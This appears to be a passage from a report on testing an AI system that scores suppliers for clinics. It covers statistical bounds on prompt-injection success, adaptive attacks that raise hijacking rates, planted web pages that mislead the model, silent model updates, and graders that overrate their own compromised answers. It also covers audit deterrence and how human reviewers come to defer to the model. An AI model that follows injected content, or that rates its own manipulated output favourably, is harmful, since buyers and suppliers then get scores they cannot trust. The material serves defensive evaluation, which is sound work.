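Suppose none of 264 attacks succeeds. If the trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate *p* is the value that would produce this result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^264 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.1%.

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so the clinics would need about 3,000 successful defences and no failures to bring it down to 0.1%.

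Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved this clean result in SearchGEO, but the trials were not independent. Chen and colleagues tried six attacks on each of 44 questions, and a model that resists one attack on a question may be more likely to resist the other five. In the extreme case, all six attacks on a question always succeed or fail together, which leaves only 44 independent trials and raises the bound to 6.6%.

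Either bound applies only to attacks like those tried. Luo and Chen's altered pages fooled the same model about half the time.

Real attackers also adapt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes tests on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in 2024. The best standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the best attack that testers developed for this model. On another set of tasks, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is old, but the problem persists. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% when the attacker could see the results and revise the attack.

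The clinics should therefore let a tester see the score after each attempt and try again, and report how many attempts they allowed.

### Repeating the test when the model changes

A test result applies to the model, instructions and search tool that the operator tested. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers had the chatbot Grok 4 rate a pseudo-scientific text in October 2025. Its ratings on the website ranged from 10 to 92, but two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, although the provider had documented no new version. Ratings through the programming interface averaged 24.8 both times, so results from one way of accessing a model may not hold for another.

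Even a dated version name may not guarantee that a model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in one dated version of GPT-4o in May but in none of the eight repeat runs in June. The researchers infer an unannounced update, but this is a single case.

The operator's own settings can also affect how an assessor behaves. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its behaviour looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator that turns off reasoning to save money should therefore test its assessor again.

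*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that operators can reuse task definitions and scoring procedures from one test to the next, and recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it. The clinics could rerun 20 saved pairs every week and repeat the full test if the scores shift or the provider announces a change. They should also hold back some cases so that nobody can tune the assessor to pass them.

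### Who grades the test

Software can count changes of band, but checking whether a written report repeats a planted claim requires reading it. Operators often use a language model for this, which should not be the one that wrote the report. In SearchGEO, models greatly overrated their own compromised answers, but when an attack had failed, their ratings were only 0.05 points above an outside model's. A model's rating of its own work is therefore least reliable when an attack has succeeded, perhaps because the content that misled the model also influences its rating.

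An outside model also makes mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes measuring them on a small set of cases that people have labelled. Suppose the grading model flags 90% of manipulated reports and 5% of clean ones, and in the full test it flags 10%. The estimated share of manipulated reports is

(10% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) ≈ 5.9%.

### Random audits

No test will help an assessor detect a lie about internal systems that leaves no public trace. The buyer can still make such lies unprofitable. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the model in which companies adapt to a scoring rule. Cheating stops paying when

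chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ gain from cheating.

A company that fakes evidence stands to lose the contract as well as pay any penalty if it is caught. Its gain from faking is what it would earn after paying for the fake, minus what it would earn from its best honest option.

In the earlier example of the £20,000 contract, a false page about patching cost £1,000 and real patching would have cost a weak hosting firm £60,000. The firm's best honest option is to do without the contract, so it gains £19,000 by cheating. If the clinics' contract also imposes a £30,000 penalty for false claims, the firm loses £50,000 when caught. The clinics deter it if they detect at least

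19,000 ÷ 50,000 = 38%

of false claims. A more secure firm that could comply for £5,000 would save only £4,000 by lying, so an 8% chance of detection is enough. Without the penalty, a weak firm risks only the £20,000 contract, and the clinics would have to detect 95% of false claims.

The clinics can't audit everyone in depth, so they have to choose whom to audit. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies audits of applicants who must reach a pass mark. The incentive to lie is smallest when everyone who could have passed by lying has the same chance of being audited. If auditors checked some lies less often than others, applicants would choose those lies. Auditors should skip anyone who would have passed on verified information alone.

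Spreading 20 audits a year evenly across 200 suppliers gives each a 10% chance of being audited. But perhaps only 50 of them need unverified claims to reach the "high" band. Limiting the audits to those 50 raises their chance to 40%. If an audit exposes 95% of false claims, the chance of detection is then 38%, just enough to deter the weak firm.

Extra audits can harm honest companies, because auditors sometimes wrongly accuse them. If this happens in 2% of audits and all 50 suppliers are honest, auditing 20 of them leads to 0.4 wrongful accusations on average, and auditing all 50 leads to one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that once audits have deterred cheating, further audits only harm honest applicants. In practice, some suppliers have more to gain from cheating than others, so extra audits may still deter a few.

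A buyer could also save money by auditing rarely and punishing harshly. With a 5% chance of detection, the weak firm would have to lose £380,000 if caught. A small firm probably couldn't pay that, and a wrongful accusation could ruin it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation that doesn't bear the cost of false accusations will prefer harsh penalties, while society is better off with more audits and milder penalties.

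### Secret or published criteria

The case for keeping criteria secret is that suppliers can't aim at criteria they don't know. Publicly traded companies, for example, began to avoid the negative words on a published list. Estornell and colleagues prove that without audits, a fixed published rule removes the incentive to lie only if it ignores everything applicants report about themselves. A buyer using such a rule would have to discard a lot of useful evidence.

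A supplier that doesn't know why it lost points can't correct a mistake or fix the right problem. Secrecy about scoring would probably hurt small firms most, because large ones can hire consultants who have seen many results. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's principles give rated companies access to their data and a right to appeal. The operator also learns from appeals about false penalties that its own tests missed.

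*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) offers a compromise in which the scorer publishes several possible rules and promises to pick one at random. Suppose the clinics publish three checklists and choose one at random after saving the suppliers' pages. A feature that appears on only one list is worth about £6,700 to a supplier on average, instead of £20,000. Spending £8,000 to move unpatched servers to a subsidiary no longer pays, but spending £5,000 on a real improvement still does. A false page that costs £1,000 still pays too, so claims that are cheap to fake also need audits.

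Suppliers respond to the audit rate they expect, so hiding the rate weakens deterrence if they underestimate it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model covers only a single encounter, and secrecy might work differently over many years. On this evidence, the clinics should announce the audit rate but not whom they will audit.

Those who run assessments have good reason to keep test attacks and exact filter settings private, since a supplier doesn't need them to contest its score. Chen and colleagues published their code, questions and overall results, but share the planted documents only with people who agree not to use them on the live web.

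### Sending cases to a person

Human review is too slow to use for every claim, so the assessor needs rules for when to ask for it. The rules below are based on the manipulations and mistakes described so far.

| Trigger | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| One more or one fewer criterion would change the band | Checks the claims that decide it |
| An important claim rests only on the supplier's word | Asks the issuer or requests dated records |
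| The displayed page and the extracted text differ | Reads the passage in question |
| The score jumps without new verified evidence | Compares saved versions of the pages |
| A serious accusation has only an anonymous source | Asks the supplier and looks for another witness |

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that sends people its low-confidence outputs and its results on adversarial tests. Low confidence is a useful extra trigger for human review, but a model that has accepted a planted claim may still give a high-confidence answer. Filters also miss cases, and one in SafeSearch caught only 44.2% of the misleading pages. Reviewers should therefore also receive a random sample of cases that triggered no review.

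People sometimes disagree with each other too. In the same *Quality Gate* study, two people judged 60 outputs and agreed on 83.3% of them, but they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. When a decision could lose a supplier a contract, the clinics should use two reviewers and written criteria.

### Reviewers who defer to the model

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. A reviewer who has to search a 90-page audit report to challenge a finding faces a similar extra effort.

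Experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four involved experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. This is encouraging for buyers with experienced security staff, but those staff may become less careful when they have hundreds of recommendations to approve.

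*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on reducing the bias. Having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation helps. Explanations can make people rely on the machine more, but they reduce reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. For Marlpit's forged certificate, a link to the certification body's register would therefore be more useful than a paragraph on why the certificate looks valid.

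The clinics can test their own reviewers by slipping altered cases from the paired test into the normal queue. If the reviewers approve 12 of 20 manipulated scores, the estimated chance that they miss one is 60%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the clinics should keep adding cases.
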